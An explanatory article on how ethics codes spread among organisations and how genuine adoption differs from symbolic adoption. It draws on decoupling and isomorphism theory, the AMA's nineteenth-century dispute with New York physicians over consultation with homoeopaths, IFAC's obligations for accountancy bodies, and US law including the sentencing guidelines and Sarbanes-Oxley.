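# How ethics codes spread among organisations, and how to tell real adoption from imitation

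## What an ethics code is and what counts as adopting it

An ethics code, or code of conduct, is a written statement of the behaviour that an organisation or profession requires of the people or firms it covers. Professional societies, trade associations and single companies all write them. The codes commonly cover bribery, conflicts of interest, the treatment of clients, safety at work and pollution. Many start with an association of firms or professionals and spread as its members take them up.

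Sociologists and management scholars who study how ethics codes spread ask why each organisation adopted its code and whether it uses it. Inferring one answer from the other is often a mistake, because a firm can follow a code it copied from a rival or ignore one it wrote itself.

### Whom a code binds

There is no standard definition of a code of conduct, according to *Multinational Corporation Codes of Conduct*, for which Bondy, Matten and Moon searched the websites of 150 large companies in Britain, Canada and Germany. Under most definitions, a code is voluntary, aims to influence the behaviour of a specified group, and sets out intentions or actions on a set of issues. "Voluntary" applies only loosely, since Bondy and her co-authors also counted many mandatory codes, which a government, a financial regulator or an industry association requires of a company.

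The "specified group" can be individual professionals. When a society of accountants writes a code, the duty falls on the accountant, who carries it from one employer to the next, and the society can discipline or expel her. Her employer has promised nothing. Other codes bind member organisations, meaning the firms, societies or national bodies that belong to the association. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, is one of these. Here the company makes the promise, and it can keep it only by getting its own staff to behave differently. Finally, a firm can write a code for itself. British American Tobacco's Standards of Business Conduct, which Bondy and colleagues use as an illustration, warns employees off conflicts of interest, bribery and insider trading. With a code of this sort the author is usually also the judge of whether anyone has broken it. (The safety frameworks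 of AI developers, their published policies on severe risks from their most capable models, began as codes of this sort.)

A code's wording also affects how easily someone can check whether it is followed. Bondy and colleagues classed 55 per cent of the codes they found as stipulative, written with words like "shall" and "not permitted" and sometimes with a threat of sanctions. Others state a philosophy and give little idea of what the company will do about it. An inspector can check whether staff obeyed a rule against accepting gifts, but it is much less clear what she would check in a statement that the company values integrity.

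The same paper warns that investors tend to take the mere existence of a code as evidence of social responsibility. Yet most of the codes in its sample dealt with traditional business concerns such as insider trading, and having a code is only the first step in adopting it.

### From signature to result

Suppose Calder Pigments, an invented company with one factory on a river, belongs to a trade association. The association issues a code that requires members to keep solvent out of public water. People loosely use the word "adoption" for four different things that might happen next.

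Formal adoption is the public or official act of taking on the code. Calder's board votes for it in March, the chief executive signs, and the association adds the company to its list. This takes an afternoon. Implementation is the staff, training, procedures and sanctions the company then uses to put the code into practice. Calder appoints a water officer, trains its shift supervisors to test each tank of waste water before they release it, and makes releasing a failed tank a disciplinary offence. Compliance is conduct that matches what the code requires. The supervisors test every tank and hold back the failures, even on the night before a large order ships. The outcome is the change the code was meant to bring about, in this case less solvent in the river.

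Calder can stop at any of these points. It may sign the code and do nothing else, which is symbolic adoption, meaning formal adoption with little or no implementation. It may appoint the officer and run the training, but the night shift may still release failed tanks because its bonus depends on volume. Or every supervisor may follow the procedure exactly while the river stays just as dirty, because most of the solvent leaves through a storm drain that the association's drafters didn't consider. If Calder also seals the drain, the amount of solvent reaching the river may fall.

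The later steps can also happen without the earlier ones. If Calder had already been testing its tanks for ten years before the code existed, an inspector would find perfect compliance even though signing the code had changed nothing. The river may recover because a tannery upstream closed. Good conduct among signatories or a cleaner river therefore does not by itself show that the code had any effect. Showing that also requires some idea of what would have happened without the code.

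The steps also differ in how easily an outsider can see them. Signing is the easiest to see because the association publishes its list of signatories, so a count of "adopters" is very often a count of signatures. Implementation shows up in budgets, job titles and training records, most of which stay inside the firm. Somebody has to watch the tanks to establish compliance, and sample the river and rule out the tannery to establish the outcome.

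### Structure kept apart from work

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) offers an explanation for why a firm would sign a code and go no further, and much of the later research builds on it. They distinguish an organisation's formal structure, meaning its offices, programmes and policies, from its daily work. Empirical research had repeatedly found that staff often broke the rules, decisions went unimplemented, and evaluation was too vague to coordinate much. These findings conflicted with the prevailing theories, which held that organisations build formal structures because they are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. If formal structure does not control the work, something else must explain why organisations keep adding to it.

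Meyer and Rowan's proposed explanation is legitimacy, the general acceptance that an organisation is a proper one and deserves support. People believe that a well-run organisation has certain things, such as a personnel department or a safety programme, and an organisation that has them finds it easier to get loans, customers and the benefit of the doubt. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking what they do for the work, though the beliefs may be true. Their closest example to an ethics code is No Smoking signs, which a building needs "regardless of their enforcement" because an owner without them risks a charge of negligence. A code of conduct on a company website could plausibly serve the same purpose.

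Ceremonial rules can conflict with an organisation's work because they are general and may not suit a particular case. Holding back a tank, for example, may cost Calder an order. The company could refuse the code and lose the support that comes with it. It could admit that the code does not fit the way the factory runs, but that would destroy the legitimacy it signed up to gain. It could promise future reform, but that would concede that the present arrangements are no good. Meyer and Rowan think that organisations mostly keep the formal structure instead and let the work proceed independently of it. This is decoupling, a lasting gap between policy and practice or, in a distinction that later writers drew, between practice and the outcome it was meant to produce. The gap must last to count as decoupling, since a firm that signed last month and has trained nobody may simply be slow.

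Decoupling survives because few people look closely at what organisations do. Managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid data on results; hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this and accept credentials at face value. If that is right, the organisations with the widest gap between their ethics code and their practice have the most reason to keep no records of it, so researchers can't assume that training records are missing at random.

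Meyer and Rowan insist that decoupled organisations act in a good faith that is "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of four decades of research by Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), says decoupling was originally conceived as a conscious disconnect, but it also cites work by Gondo and Amis (2013) on practices that became decoupled without anyone intending it. A firm's intent doesn't matter when judging whether it uses its code.

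The 1977 article offers propositions and illustrations but no systematic data. Later case studies provided some support. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe one in which an American liberal arts college had issued policies in line with affirmative action law, but its affirmative action officer still exercised a good deal of flexibility over hiring. Such cases are evidence that decoupling happens, but we can't tell from them how common it is.

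### Why organisations in one field look alike

Meyer and Rowan explain what an organisation gains by adopting the approved structure. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked how whole groups of organisations end up with the same one. They used the term isomorphism for the process by which organisations in one field come to resemble each other through coercion, imitation or professional norms. A field is a recognised area of institutional life, such as a trade together with its regulators and associations. Max Weber had attributed the spread of bureaucracy largely to market competition and the modern state, but DiMaggio and Powell argued that by their own day the state and the professions had replaced the market as the driving force.

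Coercive pressure comes from a body the organisation depends on, such as a state that passes a law or a large customer that buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who do not know what will work copy a peer that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from ideas about what is proper, which usually spread through professions because people with the same training bring the same ideas to every employer. Calder can get an ethics code through any of these pressures. The association may threaten to expel firms that do not sign. The board may be unsure what the public expects and copy the market leader's text. The new head of compliance may bring the template that everyone in her profession uses.

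These pressures can also work together. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts what DiMaggio and Powell saw at WNET, New York's public television station, after the Reagan administration cut its government funding. The station had to avoid upsetting critics in Washington, and it was also exposed to the copying and professional convergence that DiMaggio and Powell had described. It hired consultants, who recommended a top-down reorganisation of its many small, autonomous departments. The station ended up looking like any other broadcaster, and it is hard to attribute that result to one pressure alone.

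Powell (2023) sets out the argument's limits in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture looking back on the paper. Where firms compete fiercely on performance, those in the same niche will grow alike anyway, so institutional pressure isn't needed to explain the similarity. Where competition is weaker, organisations may still converge if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one of these conditions also holds: they answer to common regulation, success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or professions and certifiers are active among them. Ethics seems likely to meet the condition about success, since it is hard to say when a firm's ethics are succeeding.

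Powell also says that, as a reviewer of his own paper, he would now object that coercive pressure sounds a lot like ordinary dependence on whoever controls the resources, and that it is unclear what happens when the pressures conflict. Boxenbaum and Jonsson make a more basic objection that most researchers who invoke isomorphism show that a practice spread and assume, without checking, that the organisations became more alike. The choice of measure can also change the result. In a study of British public organisations described in the review, Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge (2009) found a high degree of isomorphism when they measured compliance with institutional pressure and a much lower degree when they measured convergence on a common practice.

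### Copied or original, used or unused

Mimetic pressure produces imitative adoption, which means adopting a code because others have, whether or not the organisation then uses it. Firms may copy codes to look respectable, and firms with that motive may decouple their codes from practice, but the motive for adopting a code doesn't settle whether it is used. Calder could have adopted its code by imitation or for other reasons, and in either case it could use the code or ignore it.

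| | Calder uses the code | Calder does not use the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopted by imitation** | The board copies a rival's code almost word for word. The officer hired to run it takes the job seriously, and supervisors begin to hold back failed tanks. | The board signs because its five largest rivals have signed. The text goes on the website and nobody trains the supervisors. |
| **Adopted for its own reasons** | After a spill that cost it a customer, the company writes rules for its tanks and disciplines people who break them. | The founder writes a code out of conviction, before anyone else in the trade has one. She gives it no budget, and bonuses still reward volume. |

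People expect the top-right and bottom-left cells, and some evidence supports this expectation. Westphal and Zajac (1997), in research that Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarise, studied long-term pay plans for chief executives. Companies that adopted the plans late, more because of institutional pressure than need, were less likely to implement them than early adopters were. Pay plans are not ethics codes, and being less likely to implement a plan does not mean never doing so, but it would be surprising if motive had no bearing on use.

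In one of the other two cells, a copied code becomes real. This can happen because adoption brings in people and expectations that the board did not plan for. Turco (2012), also covered in the same review, found that employees may refuse to go along with decoupling when it takes them too far from their professional role. Calder's water officer could be such a person. Outsiders can have a similar effect. Stevens and colleagues (2005) surveyed 302 senior financial executives and found that those under strong pressure from customers, suppliers or shareholders were less likely to decouple their company's ethics code from its strategic decisions. Executives have reasons to flatter themselves in a survey, but this evidence concerns ethics codes directly.

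The founder's sincerity is not enough to make employees follow the neglected code. When Swedish Rail carried out a radical reform, its managers expected near chaos, but rail traffic and its supervisors carried on almost undisturbed. Boxenbaum and Jonsson do not say where the idea for the reform came from, so the case cannot fill the bottom-right cell by itself. It does suggest that managers can believe they are changing an organisation when they have changed very little of its daily work.

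The table simplifies in two ways. Kennedy and Fiss (2009) found that early and late adopters alike hoped for gains in both efficiency and legitimacy, so many firms belong partly in each row. Other firms belong in neither. Of the 390 entries that Bondy and colleagues listed under reasons for adopting a code, 106 recorded only that the code was a requirement. A company that signs because its regulator or association insists is not copying anyone, nor is it acting for its own reasons in any interesting sense. The requirement also doesn't show whether the company uses the code.

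## How an association gets its members to take up a code

To get its members to adopt a code, an association can make adoption a condition of membership, publish a text for members to copy, arrange translations and courses, or persuade a government to write the code into law. As a last resort, it can expel members that refuse. Which of these will work depends a good deal on whether the members have the power to adopt a code.

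### A condition of membership

An association can make its code a condition of membership by refusing a seat to any body that has not adopted it. To join and stay in, a body must then pass a vote or change its rules. The American Medical Association (AMA), founded in 1847, is an early case that was well documented at the time. Medical societies, colleges and hospitals sent delegates to its meetings, and a local society could send one for every ten members.

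The AMA issued its code in 1847 but made adoption a condition of representation only later. Foster's notice *American Medical Association* (1857) reprints resolutions from the eighth annual meeting, in 1855, which denied representation from then on to any state or local society that had not adopted the code. On paper, the resolutions also required compliance, because a society that intentionally violated or disregarded any article would lose its seats.

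The Medical Society of the State of New York already had an ethics code, adapted in 1823 from an English work known as "Percival's Ethics". According to Piffard, in *The Status of the Medical Profession in the State of New York* (1883), the society also adopted the AMA's code in about 1850, without repealing the old one. Physicians who preferred the state code gave way for the sake of national unity. Piffard took New York's side in the quarrel that followed, but his opponents in one county society also dated the adoption to soon after 1847, in resolutions that Cosford published in *The New York Code* (1882). If both sides remembered correctly, New York adopted the code several years before the AMA required it, so the requirement cannot have been the reason.

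The dentists' experience also suggests that a national code can spread without a threat. The American Dental Association adopted a code in 1866, but a year later its members refused to require or even recommend that local societies adopt it. One prominent member said he would vote no because he had never seen the code. Yet the editor who wrote *The Code of Ethics* (1867) thought that a majority of local societies had already adopted the association's code and that two had rejected it. He was a keen supporter and was estimating, so the majority is uncertain, but he was more definite that many had adopted it within the first year.

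A condition matters more when a member is reluctant. The AMA's code forbade physicians to consult with anyone whose practice rested on an "exclusive dogma". The main target was homoeopathy, the doctrine that a substance which causes certain symptoms will, in tiny doses, cure a disease with the same symptoms. In 1870 two doctors in the Massachusetts Medical Society protested that it had homoeopaths among its members. The AMA's ethics committee found the charge proven and advised the AMA to seat the society's delegates that year, but to refuse them in future unless the society expelled its homoeopaths. *The Massachusetts Medical Society* (1871) reports that the society then resolved to expel everyone who publicly professed to practise by such a dogma. The threat plainly changed the society's policy, but the AMA might not have investigated without the two doctors' complaint.

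In New York, physicians ignored the same clause for years. Piffard recalls that in the late 1860s the New York Academy of Medicine disciplined one fellow for consulting with a homoeopath and did not do so again, even though two other fellows made it known that they would consult with homoeopaths as often as they pleased. In *New York Letter* (1883), a correspondent of a Chicago journal wrote that he knew of no such discipline in the city in fifteen years. He added that some of the physicians best known for forbidden consultations now championed the old code.

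Then, in February 1882, the state society changed the wording. *The New York State Medical Society and Ethics* (1882), a hostile editorial, concedes that the revised code copied much of the AMA's text word for word. But the new code allowed members to consult with any "legally qualified" practitioner, which in New York included licensed homoeopaths. It also put "the demands of humanity" above all restrictions in an emergency, and gave a consulting physician more freedom to keep visiting the patient.

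The AMA met in St Paul, Minnesota, that June. Several state and local societies had protested against seating the New York delegates, and the meeting referred the protests to its Judicial Council. The council compared the two codes, found that they conflicted and ruled unanimously that the New York society was not entitled to delegates. The members applauded at length, according to *The American Medical Association* (1882), an account of the meeting.

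New York kept its seats for about fifteen years while its physicians openly disregarded the consultation clause, then lost them within four months of amending it. The resolutions of 1855 covered both offences. Proving disregard would have required evidence of what physicians did with patients and that the society had tolerated it, whereas the Judicial Council could establish the amendment by reading it. An association that relies on a condition of membership will tend to enforce the part it can check from its own office, which is usually formal adoption.

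The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) runs a modern version with much more paperwork. Its members are national accountancy bodies, which are supposed to adopt a code written by an independent board, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants. IFAC sets out members' duties in seven Statements of Membership Obligations, one of which covers the ethics code. A draft revision, IFAC's *Statements of Membership Obligations (SMOs) 1-7 (Revised 202X)* (2025), adjusts the duty to match each body's legal power. The shares below come from IFAC's *International Standards* (2024), a survey of adoption at the end of 2023.

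| Authority to adopt the ethics code | Share of member bodies | What the draft requires of the body |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16% | Adopt the code and support its implementation. It may depart from a requirement in exceptional cases if it explains why this serves the public interest. |
| Shared with a government or regulator | 63% | Do the same for the part it controls, and use its "best endeavors" for the rest. |
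| None | 19% | Use its "best endeavors" to get the responsible authority to adopt the code, and help with implementation where appropriate. |

A member has used its best endeavours if it "could not reasonably do more", and it must show this itself. Each member assesses itself against the obligations, draws up an action plan for any gaps and reports its progress. IFAC may suspend or remove a member that makes no progress and cannot satisfactorily explain why.

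Members need not use the international text. The draft calls for standards "no less stringent" than the international code, which makes the code a minimum. Suppose the code barred auditors from owning shares in a client. A national body could extend the ban to the auditor's cousins, but it could not exempt holdings below a thousand dollars. The comparison is harder when a national code is stricter about gifts and laxer about fees, because someone must decide whether the stricter rule makes up for the laxer one. The draft is also inconsistent about how binding the rule is. Its preface describes the rule as a requirement, but the statement on ethics says only that members "should not" apply weaker standards, and elsewhere the draft reserves "shall" for binding provisions.

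The larger difficulty, as the table shows, is that in 82 per cent of cases a ministry or regulator has some or all of the authority to adopt the code. Calder Pigments could adopt its trade association's code by a vote of its own board, but an accountancy body in this position can't. IFAC can threaten to remove the accountancy body, but it has no power over the ministry. The best-endeavours rule is a fair response, since it would be odd to expel an institute because a ministry failed to act. But the rule also lets an institute that has made little effort blame the ministry, and outsiders will struggle to check whether the excuse is true.

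### A model text to copy or adapt

An association can also publish a code and leave other organisations to decide whether to adopt it. An adopter doesn't have to draft its own code and gets one that its peers recognise. It still has to approve the text under its own rules, and can change whatever it likes when it does.

Some of the groups that copied the AMA's code most thoroughly were ones the AMA wanted to keep out. Piffard reports that New York's homoeopaths, once they had their own societies, adopted the code almost word for word. A count of shared sentences would have put them close to full adoption, but they had replaced the clause the AMA cared about most, on consultations, with one that rejected any "test of orthodoxy". The eclectics, a rival school that had grown out of the herb and steam doctors of earlier decades, started from the same text and reversed several of its main rules.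 Their version allowed physicians to advertise, patent surgical instruments and keep the composition of their medicines secret.

The American Bar Association (ABA) has no power to license or disbar lawyers, so it relies on state authorities to adopt its Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The rules bind nobody until a state adopts them, and in most states the highest court decides whether to do so. Typically a state bar or a committee prepares a local version, invites comments and submits it to the court, which may change it again.

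Many rules can change before a state adopts them, as happened in California. The State Bar of California drafted 70 proposed rules, following the general arrangement of the ABA's. In 2018 the California Supreme Court approved 27 of them as submitted and 42 with modifications, and rejected one. These figures measure the court's changes to the State Bar's draft, not the differences between California's rules and the ABA's, because a rule the court left alone may already have departed from the ABA's wording.

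The ABA gives up uniformity in this arrangement. A lawyer who practises in two states may have different duties in each, and when the ABA amends a rule, each state decides separately whether to adopt the change. In return, courts can enforce the version their state adopts by disbarring lawyers, a kind of sanction that few associations can impose themselves.

A member may already have copied someone else's text. Chile's accountancy body, the Colegio de Contadores, long based its auditing standards on translations of American ones, because many American companies operated in Chile and many Chilean companies took part in the American stock market. IFAC spent several years urging a change, and in 2023 the Colegio announced that it would use the international standards from 2025. IFAC had to persuade the Colegio to give up a text that worked and that it had a good commercial reason to use. The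 obstacle would be the same for an ethics code.

### Translation and training

Some members are willing to adopt a code but cannot use it in its original language. The international accountancy code is issued in English. Under IFAC's draft obligations, members in non-English-speaking countries must consider whether they need a translation and, if so, use their best endeavours to obtain a timely, accurate and complete one. All members must also notify their own accountants of every new or revised standard.

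The main difficulty with translating a code is keeping the translation current. Before the 2022 edition came out in French, the most recent French text was from 2018, and the ethics board had updated the code several times in between. An accountant in Burkina Faso could have followed the French text and still have broken the current rules. IFAC produced the new translation with the Pan African Federation of Accountants, and donors supported it through a project with Gavi (the Vaccine Alliance) and the Global Fund. The accountancy institute in Burkina Faso then ran a course for trainers so that it could eventually train all its members.

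Each revision requires new translation and training, and a poor country may depend on a donor to pay for them. IFAC has told the ethics board that the pace and volume of its changes are a significant challenge for national bodies and accountants.

When the international auditing board issued new standards on quality management, it allowed two years before they took effect. In that time, national bodies and their partners translated the standards into more than 20 languages and prepared firms to use them. A longer lead time seems to be one of the easier ways for an association to help its members take up a code, though it leaves the old rules in force for longer.

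### Reference in law

When a government or regulator writes a code into national requirements, accountants have to follow it even if their institute is unenthusiastic. The association's job is to lobby for this, usually through its national member. IFAC found that the bodies that set ethics standards in each country bring the code into national requirements in three main ways. The differences matter most when the code changes, for example if the international board tightens its rule on gifts from clients.

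In the first group, 26 per cent of national standard setters, the law refers directly to the code as the international board issues it. The new rule on gifts then applies as soon as the board brings it into force, without a national vote. This route is the fastest and best preserves the wording. But it requires a country to accept future rules from a foreign board without having seen them, and a rule may bind accountants before anyone has translated it.

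Another 32 per cent also refer directly to the code, but a revision has no legal force until the authorities publish an official translation or a new official text. Until then, the old rule on gifts remains the law. The delay can last years. North Macedonia, which publishes its financial reporting standards in an official gazette, was still using a translation from 2009 when its Ministry of Finance signed the 2023 version into law in 2024. It had adopted international standards throughout that time, but in an older version than the one used elsewhere.

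The remaining 43 per cent follow what IFAC calls convergence. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.) The national body keeps its own code and gradually removes the differences from the international one. It would compare the new rule on gifts with its existing rule and might decide that no change was necessary. This approach gives the country the most control and makes it hardest for an outsider to tell what the country has adopted. The "no less stringent" test also matters most here, because the national text never has to match the international one word for word.

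Convergence is much more common for ethics than for auditing, where only 18 per cent of standard setters use it and 47 per cent refer directly to the standards as issued. One plausible reason is that many professions had their own ethics codes before an international one existed, just as New York's physicians had a code before the AMA did. IFAC attributes a slight fall in the share of jurisdictions it rates as full adopters to the slow comparisons and the rapid pace of revision.

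Lawmakers can also withdraw the powers they give an association. An act of 1827 gave New York's medical societies control over who could practise in the state. Piffard believes that in about 1842 the Orange County society used this power to bar a physician with homoeopathic leanings. With his friends' help, the physician obtained a law in 1844 that stripped the county societies of the power to exclude newcomers and in effect let anyone practise medicine. By Piffard's account, the profession did not begin to recover its control until 1880.

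### Expulsion

Expulsion deters members only if they value membership more than the freedom to do as they like, and those expelled can often join another association. In 1867 the Westchester county society in New York expelled a physician for "irregular practice". The gravest charge seems to have been that he bought sugar globules from a homoeopathic pharmacy and used them to get children to take their medicine. The state society upheld the decision. Piffard, who was arguing for the new code, points out that the physician now had to join the homoeopaths if he still wanted professional company. Piffard thought that the AMA's code had on the whole strengthened the homoeopathic societies by driving physicians into them and winning them public sympathy. This is plausible, but he gives no count of the physicians who joined.

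Expelling a large member also harms the association. Before the St Paul meeting, *The Code of Ethics of the New York State Medical Society* (1882), an editorial on New York's side, doubted that the AMA would do anything so "suicidal", since New Yorkers had contributed a quarter of the papers at its previous meeting. The AMA went ahead, but limited the damage by turning away only the society's delegates, not the New Yorkers who were permanent members in their own right. Lewis Sayre, who had refused to serve as a delegate for a society that ignored the code, took part in the meeting and helped to choose the trustees of the AMA's new journal. According to *The American Medical Association and New York's New Code* (1882), which supported the exclusion, the understanding was that the society would have a year to reconsider.

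The society used the year to confirm its decision. *The "New Code" Indorsed* (1883) gives the vote as 105 to 99. *New and Old Code of Ethics in the State of New York* (1884) records that supporters of the old code tried again in February 1884 and lost by 124 to 105. The wider margin does not prove that more physicians supported the new code, because the society's own president said that a large majority of the state's physicians preferred the old one but had not come to vote. In New York city, by the Chicago journal's account, even the best-attended meeting on the subject drew only about a quarter of the county society. Still, the threat had failed to sway the people who controlled the society.

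It also split the profession. A rival body, the New York State Medical Association, formed in 1884, and *The Ethical Schism in New York* (1900) describes the two bodies as still in court over their legal powers. Both sides had expected to win quickly. The AMA's supporters thought New York would soon rescind its code, while *The Exclusion of the New York Delegates from the American Medical Association* (1882) predicted that the AMA would adopt New York's position within a very few years.

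The AMA took twenty years to consider a rule similar to the one New York had adopted in 1882. In 1902 a committee of the association received a proposed code that allowed a physician to consult with anyone who held a state licence. The next clause still barred from fellowship anyone who advertised a sectarian practice, and *Quo Vadis?* (1902) criticised the two clauses as contradictory. New York's resistance may have helped bring about the proposal, but the homoeopaths had changed too. Before the quarrel began, their state society had declared that its members were free to use any treatment they judged useful.

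An association of national bodies that expels a member may also lose its only member in that country. The Colegio de Contadores is IFAC's only member in Chile. If IFAC had removed it for keeping the American standards, IFAC would have had no member left there to argue for the international ones.

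## Why organisations adopt codes

The Medical Society of the State of New York adopted the AMA's code several years before the AMA required it, so an association's own methods can't fully explain why codes spread. Organisations also respond to lawmakers, scandals, customers, investors, their own professional staff and the example of their peers. Each of these forces should reach some organisations sooner than others, so the order in which organisations adopt a code is a clue to their reasons.

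| Force | Who should adopt first | Who should adopt last |
|---|---|---|
| A law in force | Every organisation the law covers, at about the same date | Organisations outside the law |
| The threat of a law | Large firms and associations that expect lawmakers to notice them | Small firms that expect to escape attention |
| Scandal | The organisation in the news and others of its kind | Organisations in fields without a scandal |
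| Customers and investors | Famous brands, listed companies and suppliers to demanding buyers | Private firms whose buyers don't ask |
| Professional staff | Organisations with lawyers, compliance officers or trained managers | Small organisations that owners or volunteers run |
| Peers | Organisations with close ties to earlier adopters | Isolated organisations |

These predictions overlap a good deal. A large listed company with a famous brand should be an early adopter on almost every row, so their adopting first is weak evidence for any one force. Better evidence comes from cases where the forces would lead different organisations to adopt, or the same organisations to adopt at different dates.

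### Law and the threat of law

American law has given organisations two different reasons to have a code. The first is a discount on criminal fines. The federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which took effect in November 1991, set out how judges should calculate the fine for a convicted company, charity or union. The judge begins with a base fine, normally the largest of the offender's gain, the loss caused by the offence, and an amount based on the offence's seriousness. She then works out a culpability score, which starts at five points, rises if senior managers took part in the crime, and falls by three if the organisation had an effective programme to prevent and detect crime. The final score determines the range of multiples she applies to the base fine.

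Suppose a salesman at Calder Pigments defrauds a customer and the base fine is $1 million. With five points, Calder pays between $1 million and $2 million. With two points, it pays between $400,000 and $800,000. (The formula leaves out pollution offences, so a spill into the river would not qualify.)

A code alone does not qualify an organisation for the discount. Under the 1991 text, the organisation also had to put a senior person in charge, keep people it knew were likely to break the law out of positions of authority, train its staff, monitor them and give them a safe way to report crimes, discipline offenders consistently, and respond properly to any offence it found. It could lose the discount if senior managers were involved in the crime or it was slow to report it. The guidelines therefore reward implementation, but only after a conviction, and a company can't know in advance whether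 a judge will accept its programme. The incentive should be strongest for large firms in industries that prosecutors watch closely. It has probably weakened somewhat since 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges must consider the guidelines but need not follow them.

The second reason is mandatory disclosure. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 406 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make public companies disclose whether they had a code of ethics for their senior financial officers and, if not, why not. The SEC's 2003 rules extended this to the chief executive. A company could still lawfully have no code, but it would have to explain why to investors who had just seen Enron collapse. Adopting a code was much easier, especially if the company copied another's wording. Section 406 should therefore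 have produced a jump in formal adoption among public companies at the deadline, but it gave them little reason to do more than adopt a code.

Neither law can explain the earlier codes. Cressey and Moore, in *Managerial Values and Corporate Codes of Ethics*, analysed 119 corporate codes, most of them from the mid-1970s. To estimate either law's effect, a researcher would need to know how many companies lacked a code just before it took effect and how quickly codes were already spreading. The effect of Section 406 is also hard to isolate because the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require codes from their listed companies at about the same time, and those requirements could have caused a jump in adoption in 2003 or 2004.

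Section 406 did not apply to charities, so they offer a possible comparison with companies. Pope, Bromley and colleagues (2018), in *The Pyramid of Nonprofit Responsibility*, looked at the websites of the 100 largest American companies and 100 large charities in early 2017, and found an ethics code on 97 per cent of the company sites and 37 per cent of the charity sites. The same paper also pools 196 studies and surveys of various formal documents, which suggest that by then about 80 per cent of both companies and nonprofits had ethics codes. Many charities apparently had a code but didn't display it, so the gap between the websites doesn't show that the law made companies more likely to adopt one. Pope and colleagues suggest that people assume charities mean well, whereas companies have to persuade them.

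Lawmakers can also influence organisations without passing a law. The European Commission, for example, promoted its own voluntary environmental management scheme while reserving the right to make registration compulsory (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards*). Firms that expected compulsory registration had good reason to join early or adopt a similar standard.

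German clothing companies faced a comparable threat over working conditions in their suppliers' factories. According to Scheiber's *Dressing up for Diffusion* (2015), binding rules from the European Union or the World Trade Organization seemed possible until about 2000, when it became clear that both would leave the matter to voluntary measures. Several large companies wrote their first codes during those years. But the industry's most popular shared code spread fastest from 2007, long after the threat had receded, so most of its adopters must have had another reason.

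### Scandal

Scandals hurt American charities in the 1990s. In the best-known case, William Aramony, the head of United Way of America, was criminally convicted after his misuse of the charity's funds came to light in 1992. For *Trends in Self-Regulation and Transparency of Nonprofit Organizations in the U.S.*, Bothwell (2001) interviewed 51 charity leaders and state regulators by telephone in 1999 and 2001 about what had changed since. He describes leaders who worried that donors would lose confidence and that legislators would punish every charity for the misconduct of a few.

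Scandal therefore led charities to adopt codes partly because they feared it would prompt new and stricter laws. The existing regulators can't have frightened them, because by most accounts those regulators had too few staff to do much. One legal scholar whom Bothwell quotes called the state charity bureaus "inactive, ineffective, and overwhelmed" in 1993.

Leaders of the sector produced three national codes in 1991, 1993 and 1995, but by the end of the decade almost nobody Bothwell interviewed mentioned them. One person brought up the 1991 code and called it useless, and the other two came up only because Bothwell had reached one of their authors. His question was open-ended, so some interviewees may have known the codes but not thought them worth mentioning. Others, when prompted, said such codes had vanished from sight. Bothwell blames a lack of training, rewards and penalties. Scandal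 seems to have helped produce codes without getting thousands of charities to adopt them. It doesn't fully explain why the codes were written either, since the first came out a year before the Aramony affair.

*Managed morality* (Bromley and Orchard, 2016) traced the spread of codes of conduct among 45 American nonprofits that operate at state level. Pope and colleagues report the study's counts as none with a code in about 1990, five (11 per cent) in 2000, and more than 25 (more than 55 per cent) in 2011.

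The scandals of the early 1990s were probably not the main cause, since there were only five adopters by 2000. The sentencing guidelines, which covered nonprofits from 1991, also seem to have had little immediate effect here. A second round of scandals in the 2000s, at the Red Cross and the Nature Conservancy among others, led politicians to call for stricter rules and may help explain the later rise. The example of Sarbanes-Oxley may also have contributed, though the act was aimed mainly at public companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Charities Can Set Up Ethical Guidelines* attributes a growing interest in ethics codes to tougher laws and choosier donors.

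Pope and colleagues prefer a broader explanation. They think people have come to see organisations of every kind as independent actors with rights and responsibilities, much like individuals, and that a code is one way for an organisation to present itself as responsible. This would explain why codes spread among both charities and companies, even though different laws apply to them. But almost any steady pressure to adopt codes could have produced the three counts from 45 organisations. Choosing between the explanations would require the date each nonprofit adopted its code and some measure of its exposure to scandal, donors and professional managers before that date.

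### Customers and investors

A large customer can make adoption a condition of doing business. In 1999 Ford, General Motors and Chrysler asked all their suppliers to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Suppliers that depended on the carmakers had a strong reason to adopt it, whether or not their governments, staff or neighbours cared. Such pressure should spread a code down supply chains, from well-known buyers to little-known firms.

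Consumers mostly exert pressure by threatening a company's reputation. From 1996 the German branch of the Clean Clothes Campaign, a coalition that campaigns on working conditions, publicly attacked clothing companies over their suppliers' factories. Its targets were all large companies with well-known brands. Scheiber records that four highly visible companies, C&A, Adidas, the Otto Group and KarstadtQuelle, introduced their first codes between 1996 and 1999. Companies protecting their brands would be expected to adopt codes in this order, though the same companies also had the most to lose from new laws.

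The evidence on donors, who are roughly a charity's investors, is weaker. Bothwell cites a 1996 poll of 292 people who had given at least $10,000 to charity in the previous year. Almost 99 per cent said the scandals had made them highly sceptical of what fundraisers and charity executives claimed. Charities would worry about that, but it doesn't show whether donors would give more to a charity with a code.

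### Professional staff

Professionals can bring a code with them from their training or their last job. If this influences adoption, we would expect organisations to adopt codes soon after hiring professionals, even in fields without a scandal or a relevant law. Hwang and Powell (2009), in *The Rationalization of Charity*, studied a random sample of charities in the San Francisco Bay Area with data from 2003 and 2004. They found that charities run by paid staff and full-time managers made more use of formal practices such as strategic plans, independent audits and consultants. They did not measure ethics codes, but codes probably follow the same pattern. The causation could also run the other way, since a charity may hire professional managers because it wants to become more formal.

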